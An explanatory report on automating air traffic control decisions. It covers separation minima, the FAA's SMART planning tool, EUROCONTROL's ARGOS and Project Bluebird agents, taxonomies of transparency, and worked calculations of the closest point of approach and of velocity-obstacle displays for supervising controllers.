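# Transparency of automated decisions for aircraft: hazard displays, acknowledgements and unresolved situations

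## How aircraft are kept apart, and what is automated today

Licensed air traffic controllers on the ground keep aircraft a safe distance apart while directing them towards their destinations. They give pilots instructions mostly by voice radio and increasingly by text message. Software has helped controllers for decades by predicting where aircraft will be, and several organisations are now building software that would also choose the instructions. How much this software should show its supervisors depends on what it decides and how long they have to react.

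### Sectors, clearances and separation

No one person could watch a whole country's traffic, so air traffic control providers divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with sides, a floor and a ceiling. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe how the work is divided, based on observing two British operations rooms and interviewing controllers. One controller handles the aircraft inside the sector. Another, the planner, agrees with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will cross the boundary. Each sector has its own traffic patterns, and controllers must qualify on a sector before working it.

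Controllers move traffic by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions for an aircraft, such as a new level or heading. Every clearance has to respect the separation minimum, the smallest distance that the rules permit between two aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum that British trainees learn for en-route traffic, meaning aircraft cruising between airports. It is 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) sideways or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Only one of these is required, so an airliner may cross directly above another if they are 1,000 feet apart.

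A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum. If the breach happens, with both distances too small at the same moment, it is a loss of separation. The aircraft may still be miles apart, but at cruising speed that leaves little time. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the last 5 miles in 20 seconds.

Controllers must do more than meet the separation minimum from moment to moment. Carvell and colleagues explain that trainees learn to aim for ensured separation, which means that aircraft will stay apart even if the controller issues no further instruction. Let d(t) be the horizontal distance between two aircraft at time t, in nautical miles, and h(t) the vertical distance in feet. The pair has separation now if d(0) ≥ 5 or h(0) ≥ 1,000. It has ensured separation if, at every later time t, d(t) ≥ 5 or h(t) ≥ 1,000, with both aircraft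 flying only the clearances they already hold.

Suppose one airliner is cruising at 33,000 feet and a second, 30 miles away on a crossing track, is climbing through 28,000 feet and its crew wants to reach 35,000. The controller could clear the second aircraft all the way up and plan to stop the climb if the two seem likely to conflict. Their separation would then depend on a later instruction, and they could lose it if the controller was too busy to give that instruction or the radio frequency was blocked. So the controller clears the climb only to 32,000 feet, 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, which keeps the two separated even if the controller and pilots exchange no further messages. Later the controller may turn one aircraft to pass behind the other, which ensures horizontal separation and allows the climb to continue.

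Jets burn more fuel when this method keeps them below their cruising level, and controllers spend much of their effort lifting restrictions they imposed earlier. The method also depends on pilots following the clearances they accepted. But people have time to act when traffic is in this state, which matters a good deal once software is issuing the clearances and somebody may have to take over.

### Four layers of protection

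Several systems stand between a badly timed pair of flights and a collision. They work at very different ranges.

| Layer | Who learns what | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Planned routes and times | Traffic managers and airlines see forecasts of crowding and adjust schedules and routes | Hours to months |
| The controller, with conflict detection tools | The controller sees predicted conflicts and gives pilots clearances | Typically up to about 20 minutes |
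| Ground-based conflict alert | The controller gets a warning, with no solution attached | Up to about 2 minutes |
| Onboard collision avoidance | The pilot gets a warning, then a manoeuvre to fly | Under a minute |

Planning is meant to stop more aircraft from arriving in a sector than the controller there can handle, usually by holding some at the gate or rerouting them. It does not separate one aircraft from another.

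Inside the sector, conflict detection tools project each flight forward. Procter and Rouncefield note that the tools do this from the clearances that controllers have issued. The projection is therefore wrong if someone forgot to enter a clearance or a pilot misheard one. Controllers could not manage today's traffic without these tools, but they know about such weaknesses. They learn from colleagues which odd cases need a second look, they check one tool against another, and they are trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

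The ground-based alert is meant to catch conflicts that were missed earlier. It works mainly from the aircraft's tracked positions and rates of climb, so it can detect an aircraft that is not following its clearance. By the time it sounds, the controller has little chance to look for an efficient solution.

Onboard collision avoidance works without a controller. The system on most airliners, TCAS II, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time left until they are closest. It first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, which is an order to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres. Pilots normally fly the advisory by hand, though on some Airbus models the autopilot can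 do it. An advisory that contradicts a controller's instruction raises a separate problem. Below about 1,000 feet, the system suppresses its resolution advisories because an order to descend there could be fatal. The collision near Washington's Reagan National airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people, happened well below that height.

Software has the most authority in the last half-minute before a possible collision, when a person has no time to think, and the least in long-range planning. People still choose the clearances issued between these two stages, and researchers now want to automate that choice.

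### Why drones push towards automation

Most small drones fly below 400 feet, often outside radar coverage and with no one aboard to see other aircraft. Uncrewed traffic management, rather than air traffic control, keeps these drones apart from each other, through largely automated services that also plan their flights.

A drone company's software usually describes an intended flight as a series of airspace blocks, each with a start and end time, and sends it to a service provider. The provider's software compares these blocks with those of flights that other companies have already filed. If any overlap, the new flight changes its route or waits. After take-off, the service tracks the drone and raises an alert if it leaves its blocks. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, authorised the delivery companies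 Wing and Zipline to share airspace near Dallas in this way.

A human controller is implausible for drones over a city because the traffic is too dense. Among n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could come into conflict. Fifteen airliners in a sector make 105 pairs, most of which a trained person can dismiss at a glance, while three hundred drones over a city make 44,850. Keeping the drones 5 nautical miles apart would simplify the task, but a fair-sized city would then have room for only a handful. A delivery business also makes little sense if every drone needs its own pilot, so one person supervises many flights and sees only those that the software shows them. This person is an operator in the broad sense of someone who supervises an automated traffic system, but has never had the mental picture of the traffic that a controller builds up over a shift.

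### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

For crewed traffic, it is still undecided whether the controller or the software should have authority. Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways a controller might share a sector with an agent, meaning software that chooses instructions for aircraft. In one, the controller runs the sector and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations. In the other, the agent runs the sector, and the controller supervises and intervenes if a proposed action looks wrong.

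If the controller does nothing, a recommendation never reaches the aircraft, but an instruction that automation issues under the controller's supervision does. A controller who receives a poor recommendation can ignore it and solve the problem alone, because they have been following the traffic all along. A supervisor has to spot the error before the clearance takes effect, without having worked on the problem.

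Controllers who only supervise may also lose the skills they need to supervise well. Procter and Rouncefield cite several studies of the risk that people lose skills when they only watch. They suggest rotating roles and keeping controllers in regular hands-on practice. British controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to stay qualified.

Automation that only recommends actions also carries risk. People rely too heavily on automated advice, especially when overworked, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A tired controller who accepts every recommendation is in effect only supervising the automation, but the staffing and displays will still be designed for a controller who makes the decisions.

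### What is in service in late 2026

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. Tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but the controller decides how to resolve the conflicts. This claim is slightly too strong for the approaches to big airports, where software has long advised on the order and timing of arrivals, but it fairly describes how controllers resolve en-route conflicts.

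The most prominent new system since then is the American Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which went into limited use around Washington on 21 September 2026. The FAA bought it from the company Air Space Intelligence. Press coverage of "AI air traffic control" has made SMART easy to misunderstand. Its purpose, according to the FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), is to coordinate schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. The magazine Flying reported before the launch that SMART would first be used mainly in en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above.

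The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet from before the launch, describes SMART as "a planning layer that works alongside existing FAA systems" and leaves controllers responsible for separation. The "potential conflicts" it mentions predicting are mostly competing demands for runways and airspace that lead to delays, rather than conflicts in the controller's sense of aircraft coming too close together. The surrounding text describes airlines and the FAA planning from different data, and scheduling problems discovered when flights are already at the gate.

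FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). At launch, the FAA stated that SMART does not control aircraft and that FAA staff must review its recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). So SMART does not decide which aircraft climbs or turns, and it does not issue clearances.

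It is less clear who makes the final decision locally. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report, states that local controllers, not their managers, make the choice. In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress had already asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after the facility's leadership has accepted it, and how the FAA records such overrides. They also raised the issue of automation bias, asked for the safety evaluation, and said they had heard that some front-line staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all.

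The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November, day 50. By then, according to the agency, the system had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the averages cover only the rerouted flights, so they do not show the effect on other traffic or on controllers' workload. *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that two weeks after the extension, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive proof of validation. A telecommunications failure had stopped departures nationwide on 13 November. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, saying that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

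A planning tool that cannot send instructions to aircraft cannot misdirect one itself, but it can still send too much traffic into a sector, and the controller there will have to manage the excess.

EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, is developing a prototype called ARGOS to support or make controllers' decisions at its Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and north-west Germany. The undated *ARGOS Factsheet* explains that present aids only detect conflicts, whereas ARGOS would find the set of conflict-free solutions and propose the best of them to the controller. Under certain conditions, such as night traffic, ARGOS would carry out the solution itself. It would therefore switch from recommending to controlling within a single shift, and the controller would need to know at all times which it was doing.

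As of January 2026, ARGOS was not in operation. Carvell and colleagues call it the closest any system has come to automating these decisions, but say it relies on hand-built heuristics instead of recent AI methods. They blame the slow progress, after more than fifty years of research, largely on academics who simplify the task until their preferred technique can solve it. They may be biased because they built a more realistic test themselves, but it is hard to dispute that an agent's performance in a simplified sector shows little about how it would perform in a real one.

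The test comes from Project Bluebird, a British research partnership between the air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, with public funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The project has built a simulation of British airspace and is developing agents to control traffic in it. Instructors from NATS's training college assess the agents against the practical course that human trainees take.

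## What transparency means for a traffic system

NATS's instructors can watch an agent work a simulated sector and discuss its clearances afterwards. A controller supervising the same agent in live traffic has far less time, and usually needs more information than the clearance itself to judge it. Transparency commonly means supplying this extra information. The term is awkward because software engineers also call a component transparent when its users never notice it, which is nearly the opposite.

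ISO 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, treats transparency as making appropriate information about a system available to the relevant stakeholders, according to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange. This leaves open which information is appropriate and which stakeholders are relevant. Under a stricter definition, a system would be transparent to a particular person about a particular question if that person could learn the true answer from what the system shows within a set time. A complete log of an agent's calculations may make it transparent to an accident investigator who has six months to read it, but not to a controller who has 40 seconds. The answer must be true because a display that gives a plausible but false reason for a turn leaves the controller worse informed than one that gives no reason.

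### Three accounts of what to show

Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, sorted earlier research by whether it started from the user, the working environment or the model. A scenario they wrote for a survey of controllers and drone experts illustrates the difference. A drone carrying emergency supplies from a hospital in Rotterdam to one in Delft must cross near the runway of Rotterdam The Hague Airport just as a crewed aircraft is about to land. The traffic management system predicts a conflict and works out a new route for the drone while a human supervisor watches.

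Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory based their 2014 model of transparency on the user's situation awareness, or grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley had earlier divided situation awareness into perceiving things, understanding them and projecting what they will do next. Chen's model has a matching level of transparency for each: what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. At the first level the supervisor would see that the drone is turning left, at the second that it is avoiding the landing aircraft, and at the third that it should pass well behind and reach Delft two minutes late. Zou and Borst object that the model does not explicitly cover how the agent arrives at its decisions, which people want to know when it does something unexpected.

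The ecological approach, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, starts from the limits of the task. Physics and airspace rules bind a person and a machine alike, so a display of those limits gives both a common ground. The skill lies in drawing a limit so that the viewer can see its consequences directly. Designers could show the drone's remaining charge as a battery symbol, but the supervisor would then have to work out which detours it allows. Let A be the drone's position, B its destination and R the distance it can still fly. The drone can detour through a point P only if

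|AP| + |PB| ≤ R.

In still air, the points a drone can pass through on its way from A to B with its remaining range fill an ellipse with A and B as its foci. If A and B are 12 kilometres apart and the drone can fly another 15, the ellipse extends 4.5 kilometres to each side of the midpoint of the direct route. If the drone can fly only 13, the ellipse extends 2.5 kilometres. This drop in range would shrink a battery symbol by about an eighth, but it reduces the room for a sideways detour by almost half. With the ellipse drawn on a map, the supervisor can see at once whether a route stays inside it.

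Explainable AI starts from the model and tries to make its workings intelligible. One well-known method, LIME, approximates a complicated model around a single decision with a simple one that people can read. Another, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. For the drone's route planner, the equivalent is a picture of the search, including the routes the planner tried and abandoned.

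How transparency is defined affects what gets built. Three European research projects all worked on resolving conflicts in air traffic control. ARTIMATION showed a heat map of the trajectories its algorithm had explored, MAHALO showed a diagram of the available solutions, and TAPAS showed tables of predicted closest points of approach and suggested actions.

### One rerouting in seven categories

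Zou and Borst keep all three accounts. Operational transparency covers the proposed solution, its purpose and its expected outcomes. Domain transparency covers the constraints on any solution. Engineering transparency covers the solutions the algorithm explored, the costs it assigned to them and the process of computation. These seven categories range from the operator's goals to the workings of the algorithm.

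For the hospital drone, the solution is the new route, drawn beside the old one, with the planned action at each waypoint, such as a change of heading or a short wait. The planner's purpose, to find the quickest route without a conflict, fits in a line of text. An algorithm that balances several weighted goals would be much harder to describe.

The expected outcomes are predictions for both routes. For the old route, the supervisor can see where and when the drone would lose separation from the landing aircraft, how close the two would come and how probable the loss is. This explains why the drone turned. For the new route, the display shows the time, place and distance of the closest point of approach, and the remaining probability of a loss of separation.

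The display next shows the domain constraints: a circle around the crewed aircraft marking the required separation, an ellipse marking where the drone's battery allows it to manoeuvre, the boundary of the area approved for its mission, and the wind. These help the supervisor judge the route and explain why the planner did not search a wider area.

The remaining categories require some idea of how the planner works. It lays a grid over the area and extends candidate routes from cell to cell. The explored solutions are the cells it tried and the branching routes through them. The cost values rank those routes. Planners of this kind commonly give each cell n the cost

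f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the flying time from the start to the cell and h(n) is the estimated time from there straight to the destination. Suppose a cell north of the runway costs 4 + 5 = 9 minutes and one to the south costs 3 + 7 = 10. The planner extends the northern route first, and goes back to the southern one if every northern continuation runs into the circle around the landing aircraft or costs more than 10 minutes. The computational process is this sequence of steps, which the display can replay as an animation.

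Cost values and expected outcomes are both numbers attached to a route, but they can rank routes differently. Zou and Borst's planner minimises time and does not account for uncertainty. It therefore gives a lower cost to a route that clears the circle by 50 metres than to one that clears it by a kilometre but takes ten seconds longer. The costs would not show the supervisor this difference in clearance, but the predicted minimum separation would.

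If the planner finds no route at all, the supervisor can find out why by checking the categories in order. The predictions for the old route come first, and they show that a newly arrived aircraft is in the way. The constraints may then show that a headwind has shrunk the ellipse until no detour fits inside it. If there still seems to be room, the fault may lie in the search. For example, the grid may be so coarse that every cell in a narrow but usable gap overlaps a forbidden area, and the planner treats the gap as closed. A supervisor with only operational information could not distinguish this fault from a case where no route exists.

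Supervisors do not necessarily need to see the algorithm's search on their screens all day. The TAPAS researchers concluded that operational information may be enough for controllers to trust an AI system. Zou and Borst reconcile this with explainable AI by arguing that people who get the safe route they expected have little reason to ask how the algorithm found it, but start asking when it fails. The 24 controllers and drone experts they surveyed gave answers broadly consistent with this, though none of them had used the displays in live or simulated traffic.

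The taxonomy best fits traditional route planners, because they search a graph and leave a record of the routes they explored. A neural network trained to issue headings may leave no such record. Zou and Borst sketch an extension in which engineering transparency covers the training data, the training algorithm and the trained model, but they say it still needs validation. This extension would probably help developers more than supervisors, who can do little with a description of the training data while a drone is approaching a runway.

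### The same words for different things

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Project Bluebird researchers Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) instead call an agent transparent if it supports explainability, meaning how it makes a decision, and interpretability, meaning why. They cite the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, for this distinction, but in that framework transparency is a separate property that concerns what happened.

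After talking to controllers, the researchers chose one display technique for each property. For explainability, the screen marks the relevant aircraft, meaning those that materially restrict what the agent can safely and efficiently do with the aircraft in question. For interpretability, it shows the agent's plans. They tried both techniques on a rule-based agent called Hawk and on Falcon, an agent that optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Neither technique shows the agent's calculations. A controller can see from the marked aircraft which traffic mattered, and most people would call that a reason, but Zou and Borst would place it near the domain constraints.

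The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "explainability" for nearly the whole field. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. Each piece of such information is an explanation. EASA divides explainability by audience, with operational explainability for pilots and controllers, who want explanations that suit their task. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators want the inner workings in detail, which EASA covers under development and post-operations explainability.

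| What someone wants to know | Zou and Borst | Procter and colleagues | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which traffic limits this aircraft's options? | Domain transparency, roughly | Explainability | Operational explainability |
| What will the agent do with this aircraft next? | Operational transparency | Interpretability | Operational explainability, on a generous reading |
| How did the algorithm search for the plan? | Engineering transparency | Neither display technique shows it | Mainly development and post-operations explainability |

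The reading in the table's middle row has to be generous because EASA's definition strictly covers only how a system produces its results. Controllers tend to ask first what the results are and what will follow from them. EASA has since used broader language. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) put "transparency and explainability" under one heading, as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. EASA is also revising the concept paper itself. The draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June, which was still a proposal in September, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to systems that act with a remote human supervisor or none.

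Other research has added to the confusion. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a system's internal workings and decisions, and attributes three types to EASA, although the 2024 concept paper has two. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) analyses the existing definitions and adds its own unified ones. These differences could matter in a contract. If a provider ordered an "explainable" agent and expected to inspect its internal workings, a supplier who followed Bluebird's usage could instead deliver one that highlights the relevant aircraft, and the provider would have grounds for complaint.

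### Trust, competence and familiarity

Transparency concerns what a person can find out about a system. Competence is how good the system's decisions are. Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the system. Acceptance is following its advice, which a busy operator may do without much trust. Strategic conformance is how closely the system's solution matches the way the individual controller would have solved the problem. Each of these can occur without the others, although designers often hope to achieve them together.

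A clear display can give controllers a sound reason to trust an agent less, by showing them where it is not very competent. Hawk treated one flight as relevant to a faster one behind it. The controllers who were watching disagreed because the difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. The screen marked the aircraft, so the controllers could see that Hawk was being too cautious. Procter and colleagues add that controllers may distrust even an agent that is both transparent and safe if its controlling falls short of their professional standards. One controller who had watched an agent repeatedly fail to plan early described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it".

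If the drone planner showed only its new routes, its supervisors would have no way to pick out the first bad one. They would have no reason to supervise if they knew that every route was safe, but they only ever know that the routes have been safe so far. This is an argument for transparency wherever a person has the job of catching errors, though it is weaker where nobody has time to catch them. Pilots follow a TCAS resolution advisory without seeing how the unit calculated it, relying on their training and on engineers who examined the logic beforehand. The system is largely opaque to the pilot in those seconds but transparent to the people who approved it. EASA likewise accepts that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough, and that other safeguards may have to address the remaining risk.

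A plan is most misleading when it is familiar but chosen for the wrong reason. Suppose the supervisor would have sent the hospital drone behind the landing aircraft, and the planner does the same. Strategic conformance is perfect, but the planner chose that route because its data still contained yesterday's temporary no-fly zone, which blocked the way in front. Once the zone is deleted, the planner may send the next drone very close in front of an arriving aircraft. Operational transparency would not have revealed the problem, because the route and its predicted outcomes were accurate. A map of the constraints would have, provided that the supervisor checked it instead of approving the route because they liked it.

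People also read reasons into behaviour. Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance, yet Procter and colleagues note that controllers can infer from its past clearances whether it behaves as if it had a plan. Someone who concluded that it had one would predict its behaviour well until a real plan would have led it to act differently.

It is therefore important to check that an explanation gives the real reason for a decision. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital* (2026), which concerns a simulation of British en-route airspace, includes the claim that agents can explain their plans "with sufficient accuracy and fidelity". It connects this claim with EASA's objective that explanations be valid, and relies on human assessments for evidence. Assessors can tell whether an explanation makes sense to a controller, but to find out whether it is true, they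 would also need to change the supposed cause and run the simulation again. If an agent attributes a turn to a particular aircraft, and still makes the turn after the assessors remove that aircraft, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

### Should transparency raise acceptance?

Much of the money spent on transparency rests on the hope that controllers who understand automated advice will accept it. The argument, set out in full, runs like this:

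1. The display gives controllers true information about the advice and the reasons for it.
2. With this information, controllers understand the advice better.
3. The better controllers understand the advice, the more merit they find in it.
4. Controllers accept more of the advice in which they find merit.

If all four hold, a more transparent display raises acceptance.

The MAHALO team began with this assumption and came to doubt it. They varied transparency and strategic conformance separately in an experiment, and found no strong effect of transparency on controllers' responses. In their final report, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, they use a thought experiment to challenge the third premise. If the automation is poor, controllers who understand its advice better should see less merit in it and accept it less often. They suggest that transparency should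 "optimize" acceptance instead of increasing it.

The objection seems to me decisive against any general claim that transparency raises acceptance, and a little arithmetic shows how much it changes.

Suppose 70 of every 100 pieces of advice are good, and controllers with a plain display accept 90. With a perfect display, they would accept only the 70 good ones, so acceptance would drop by 20 points and the traffic would be safer. If they had accepted only 50 with the plain display, the perfect display would have raised acceptance by 20 points. In general, if q is the share of advice that is good and a is the share that controllers accept with the plain display, a perfect display changes acceptance by q − a, which can be positive or negative.

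A better measure of a display is therefore the gap

P(accept | good advice) − P(accept | bad advice),

which is 0 if controllers accept good and bad advice equally often and 1 if they always tell the two apart. An experiment in which all the advice is good cannot measure this gap. Acceptance might rise in such a trial because controllers understood the advice, or because a confident explanation persuaded them, and the second effect would be dangerous on the day the advice was bad.

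The other premises have weaknesses too. More information does not always bring more understanding. Controllers who watched Falcon found that its complete plans for every aircraft gave them "a lot to interpret". Controllers may also see the merit in advice but still prefer their own solution. MAHALO's advisories resolved each conflict by moving one aircraft, whereas some controllers would have turned both slightly. CORDIS's report warns that even personalised advice can push controllers towards a particular way of solving the problem, and that comparing it with their own plan is extra work.

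The MAHALO objection holds only if the display exposes whatever is wrong. If the drone planner uses the wrong wind values, it will choose a poor route and then use the same values to predict a comfortable separation. The supervisor will see a clear route with reassuring numbers beside it, and will probably accept it. Showing those wind values would help only if the supervisor can compare them with another source, such as the airport's own measurements.

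## Displaying a predicted conflict

A wrong wind value makes a traffic system miscalculate an aircraft's speed over the ground. An error of a few per cent in that speed can change whether the system predicts a conflict. The simplest case is two aircraft flying straight at the same level, each at constant speed.

### One encounter in numbers

Let r be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v its relative velocity. After t minutes the relative position is r + vt, and the square of the distance between the two aircraft is

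|r + vt|² = r·r + 2t(r·v) + t²(v·v).

As a function of t this is a parabola that opens upwards. Its lowest point is where the slope, 2(r·v) + 2t(v·v), equals zero, so the closest point of approach comes at

t = −(r·v)/(v·v),

and the distance there is |r + vt| with this value of t. If t is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart and will never be closer than they are now. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, describe the closest point of approach as the most commonly used measure in aviation for detecting conflicts.

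Suppose an eastbound aircraft starts at the origin at 8 nautical miles a minute, which is 480 knots. A northbound aircraft, 40 miles to the east and 34 to the south, flies at the same speed. Then

r = (40, −34)
v = (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8)
t = 592/128 ≈ 4.6 minutes
r + vt = (3, 3), a distance of √18 ≈ 4.2 miles.

The northbound aircraft crosses in front, and the two pass 4.2 miles apart, 0.8 miles less than the 5-mile minimum. They lose separation shortly before the closest point. Setting the squared distance between them equal to 25 gives a quadratic equation whose solutions are about 4.4 and 4.9 minutes, so the loss lasts roughly 28 seconds.

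If the northbound aircraft flies 5% (24 knots) faster, v becomes (−8, 8.4), the two aircraft pass 5.5 miles apart and the conflict disappears. If it flies 5% slower, they pass 2.9 miles apart. A tailwind 14 knots stronger than forecast would be enough to remove the conflict.

The speed change has this much effect only because more than four minutes remain for the difference to build up. If the northbound aircraft speeds up by 5% two minutes before the closest point, the pair still pass 4.8 miles apart and lose separation.

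### An alert, two numbers or a probability

The least a system can show is an alert. EUROCONTROL's reference design for ground-based alerts includes a linear prediction filter, which extends each aircraft's track in a straight line and checks whether any pair will come too close. With a two-minute look-ahead and a 5-mile threshold, it would not trigger an alert in the worked case for another 2.4 minutes. Both aircraft's labels would then start flashing, while the pair were still 26 miles apart. The controller would know which two aircraft to look at, but not how close they will come or which of them to turn.

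A display of time and distance adds "4.6 minutes, 4.2 miles". This is enough to rank the conflict against others, though it matters whether the display gives the time to the loss of separation or to the closest point. In the worked case, the loss of separation begins only 14 seconds before the closest point. When one aircraft is closing on another at 12 knots along the same track, it begins 25 minutes before, so a countdown to the closest point would still look reassuring long after the pair had lost separation.

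People and software may also measure danger differently. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) noted that controllers think of separation as a distance, whereas TCAS issues resolution advisories based on time. It cited a simulator study in which pilots on parallel approaches often did not follow the advisories. Pritchett and Hansman, who ran the study, attributed this to the pilots judging by distance.

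The argument for showing a probability is that neither number indicates how easily a small error could change the prediction. To compute a probability, the system needs a model of its own errors. Suppose that the only uncertainty is the northbound aircraft's speed, which follows a normal distribution around 480 knots. The two aircraft lose separation if the true speed is between about 335 and 494 knots. The probability of this is 93% if the standard deviation is 2% of the mean speed, and 72% if it is 5%.

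The aircraft are in the same places in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from what the designers assumed about errors. With the 5% assumption, the figure also rises from 72% to 92% by two minutes before the closest point, even if both aircraft fly exactly as predicted. A controller who saw it rising might reasonably think something had gone wrong.

A probability of losing separation also does not measure how severe the loss would be. If the eastbound aircraft turned left by 10°, the two would pass a third of a mile apart. With a speed error of only 1%, the display would put the chance of a loss above 99% for both that near-collision and the original 4.2-mile pass. A range of distances, such as "between 2.9 and 5.5 miles", might be better because it conveys both uncertainty and severity, although it depends on the same assumptions about errors.

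### The aircraft in the way

Suppose a third aircraft is flying east 6 miles to the right of the eastbound one, level with it and at the same speed. It is not in conflict with any other aircraft, so no alert will include it. A right turn would take the eastbound aircraft further behind the northbound one, but towards the third. Even a 2° turn would bring it within 5 miles of the third aircraft after 3.6 minutes, before the northbound aircraft is out of the way.

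Project Bluebird's technique of marking the relevant aircraft on the screen suits this situation. A controller who wonders why the agent did not simply turn right would see the third aircraft marked and probably work out the reason.

The system can find the relevant aircraft with a method that can also test explanations. It removes each aircraft in turn, plans again, and marks the aircraft if the plan changes. This fails when two aircraft block the same option. If a fourth aircraft were flying just beyond the third, removing either one would leave the right turn blocked, so the plan would stay the same and the screen would mark neither. The system would also have to remove aircraft in groups, and the number of groups grows quickly with traffic. Marking also does not show how much room is left. The screen would look the same whether the third aircraft ruled out every right turn or only the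 sharpest ones.

### Safe and unsafe headings and speeds

A solution space diagram, like the one in MAHALO, directly shows how much room an aircraft has left to manoeuvre. It colours each combination of heading and speed the aircraft could adopt according to whether it would lead to a loss of separation.

To build one for the eastbound aircraft, draw a circle of 5 miles around the northbound aircraft, and then draw the two lines from the eastbound aircraft that just touch the circle. The northbound aircraft is 52.5 miles away, so these lines form a narrow cone that extends

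arcsin(5/52.5) ≈ 5.5°

to each side of the direct line between the two. If the eastbound aircraft's velocity relative to the northbound one points into the cone, they will lose separation. Controllers give headings and speeds relative to the air or the ground, not to other aircraft, so the last step is to add the northbound aircraft's velocity to every point in the cone. The shifted cone is called a velocity obstacle. Each further aircraft adds its own, and whatever they leave uncovered is safe.

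At its present speed, the eastbound aircraft would lose separation on any heading from about 070° to 092°. It is now on 090°, close to the right-hand edge of that range. The diagram would show that a small right turn would avoid the conflict and a small left turn would not, which the time and distance alone would not show.

| Change made now | Distance at the closest point |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 miles |
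| Eastbound aircraft turns right 2° | 5.2 miles |
| Eastbound aircraft turns right 10° | 8.8 miles |
| Eastbound aircraft turns left 10° | 0.3 miles |
| Eastbound aircraft turns left 25° | 7.2 miles |
| Eastbound aircraft slows by 5% | 5.6 miles |

With the third aircraft present, a second velocity obstacle would cover the right turns. Slowing down and the wide left turn would remain.

The diagram's weakness is that it separates safe headings from unsafe ones too sharply. The calculation counts 093° as safe, and the screen shows it in the same colour as 120°, but a slight change in the wind would make 093° unsafe. In its basic form, the calculation also assumes that the aircraft turns instantly and then holds its new heading, and that all other aircraft fly straight on. Zou and colleagues leave turning dynamics and uncertainty out of their own model and suggest adding a buffer to the minimum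 separation, as controllers do. With 7 miles instead of 5, the unsafe headings would run from about 065° to 096°.

Other displays draw the same limits on the map. One shades the parts of an aircraft's possible tracks where a conflict would arise, and another shades the places where adding a single waypoint would lead to a conflict. In 2024, the Maastricht centre began using a display based on velocity obstacles to help controllers resolve conflicts. According to Zou and colleagues, experiments have found that such tools support controllers effectively, but the tools do not necessarily make traffic more efficient, and the solutions people find with them are often not the best available.

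Their own route planner searches through successive solution spaces, so it can propose a path with several turns and show the limits that shaped each one. In a Dutch sector, the fastest version took 3.2 milliseconds on average to find a path, quick enough to respond while a controller tries out alternatives. The study did not include controllers, so it is still unknown whether they understand the planner's paths any better.

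In *Detect and Avoid (DAA) Automation Maneuver Study*, Bartik, Darrah and colleagues (2017) tested for the US Air Force whether a display that shows more of the algorithm helps pilots. Each of 22 pilots flew a simulated drone past other traffic six times. The simplest display had a coloured arc of safe and unsafe headings and a similar scale for altitude. The two more elaborate displays also showed whether a manoeuvre that looked safe would lead to trouble at the next step, and one of them showed combined turns and climbs.

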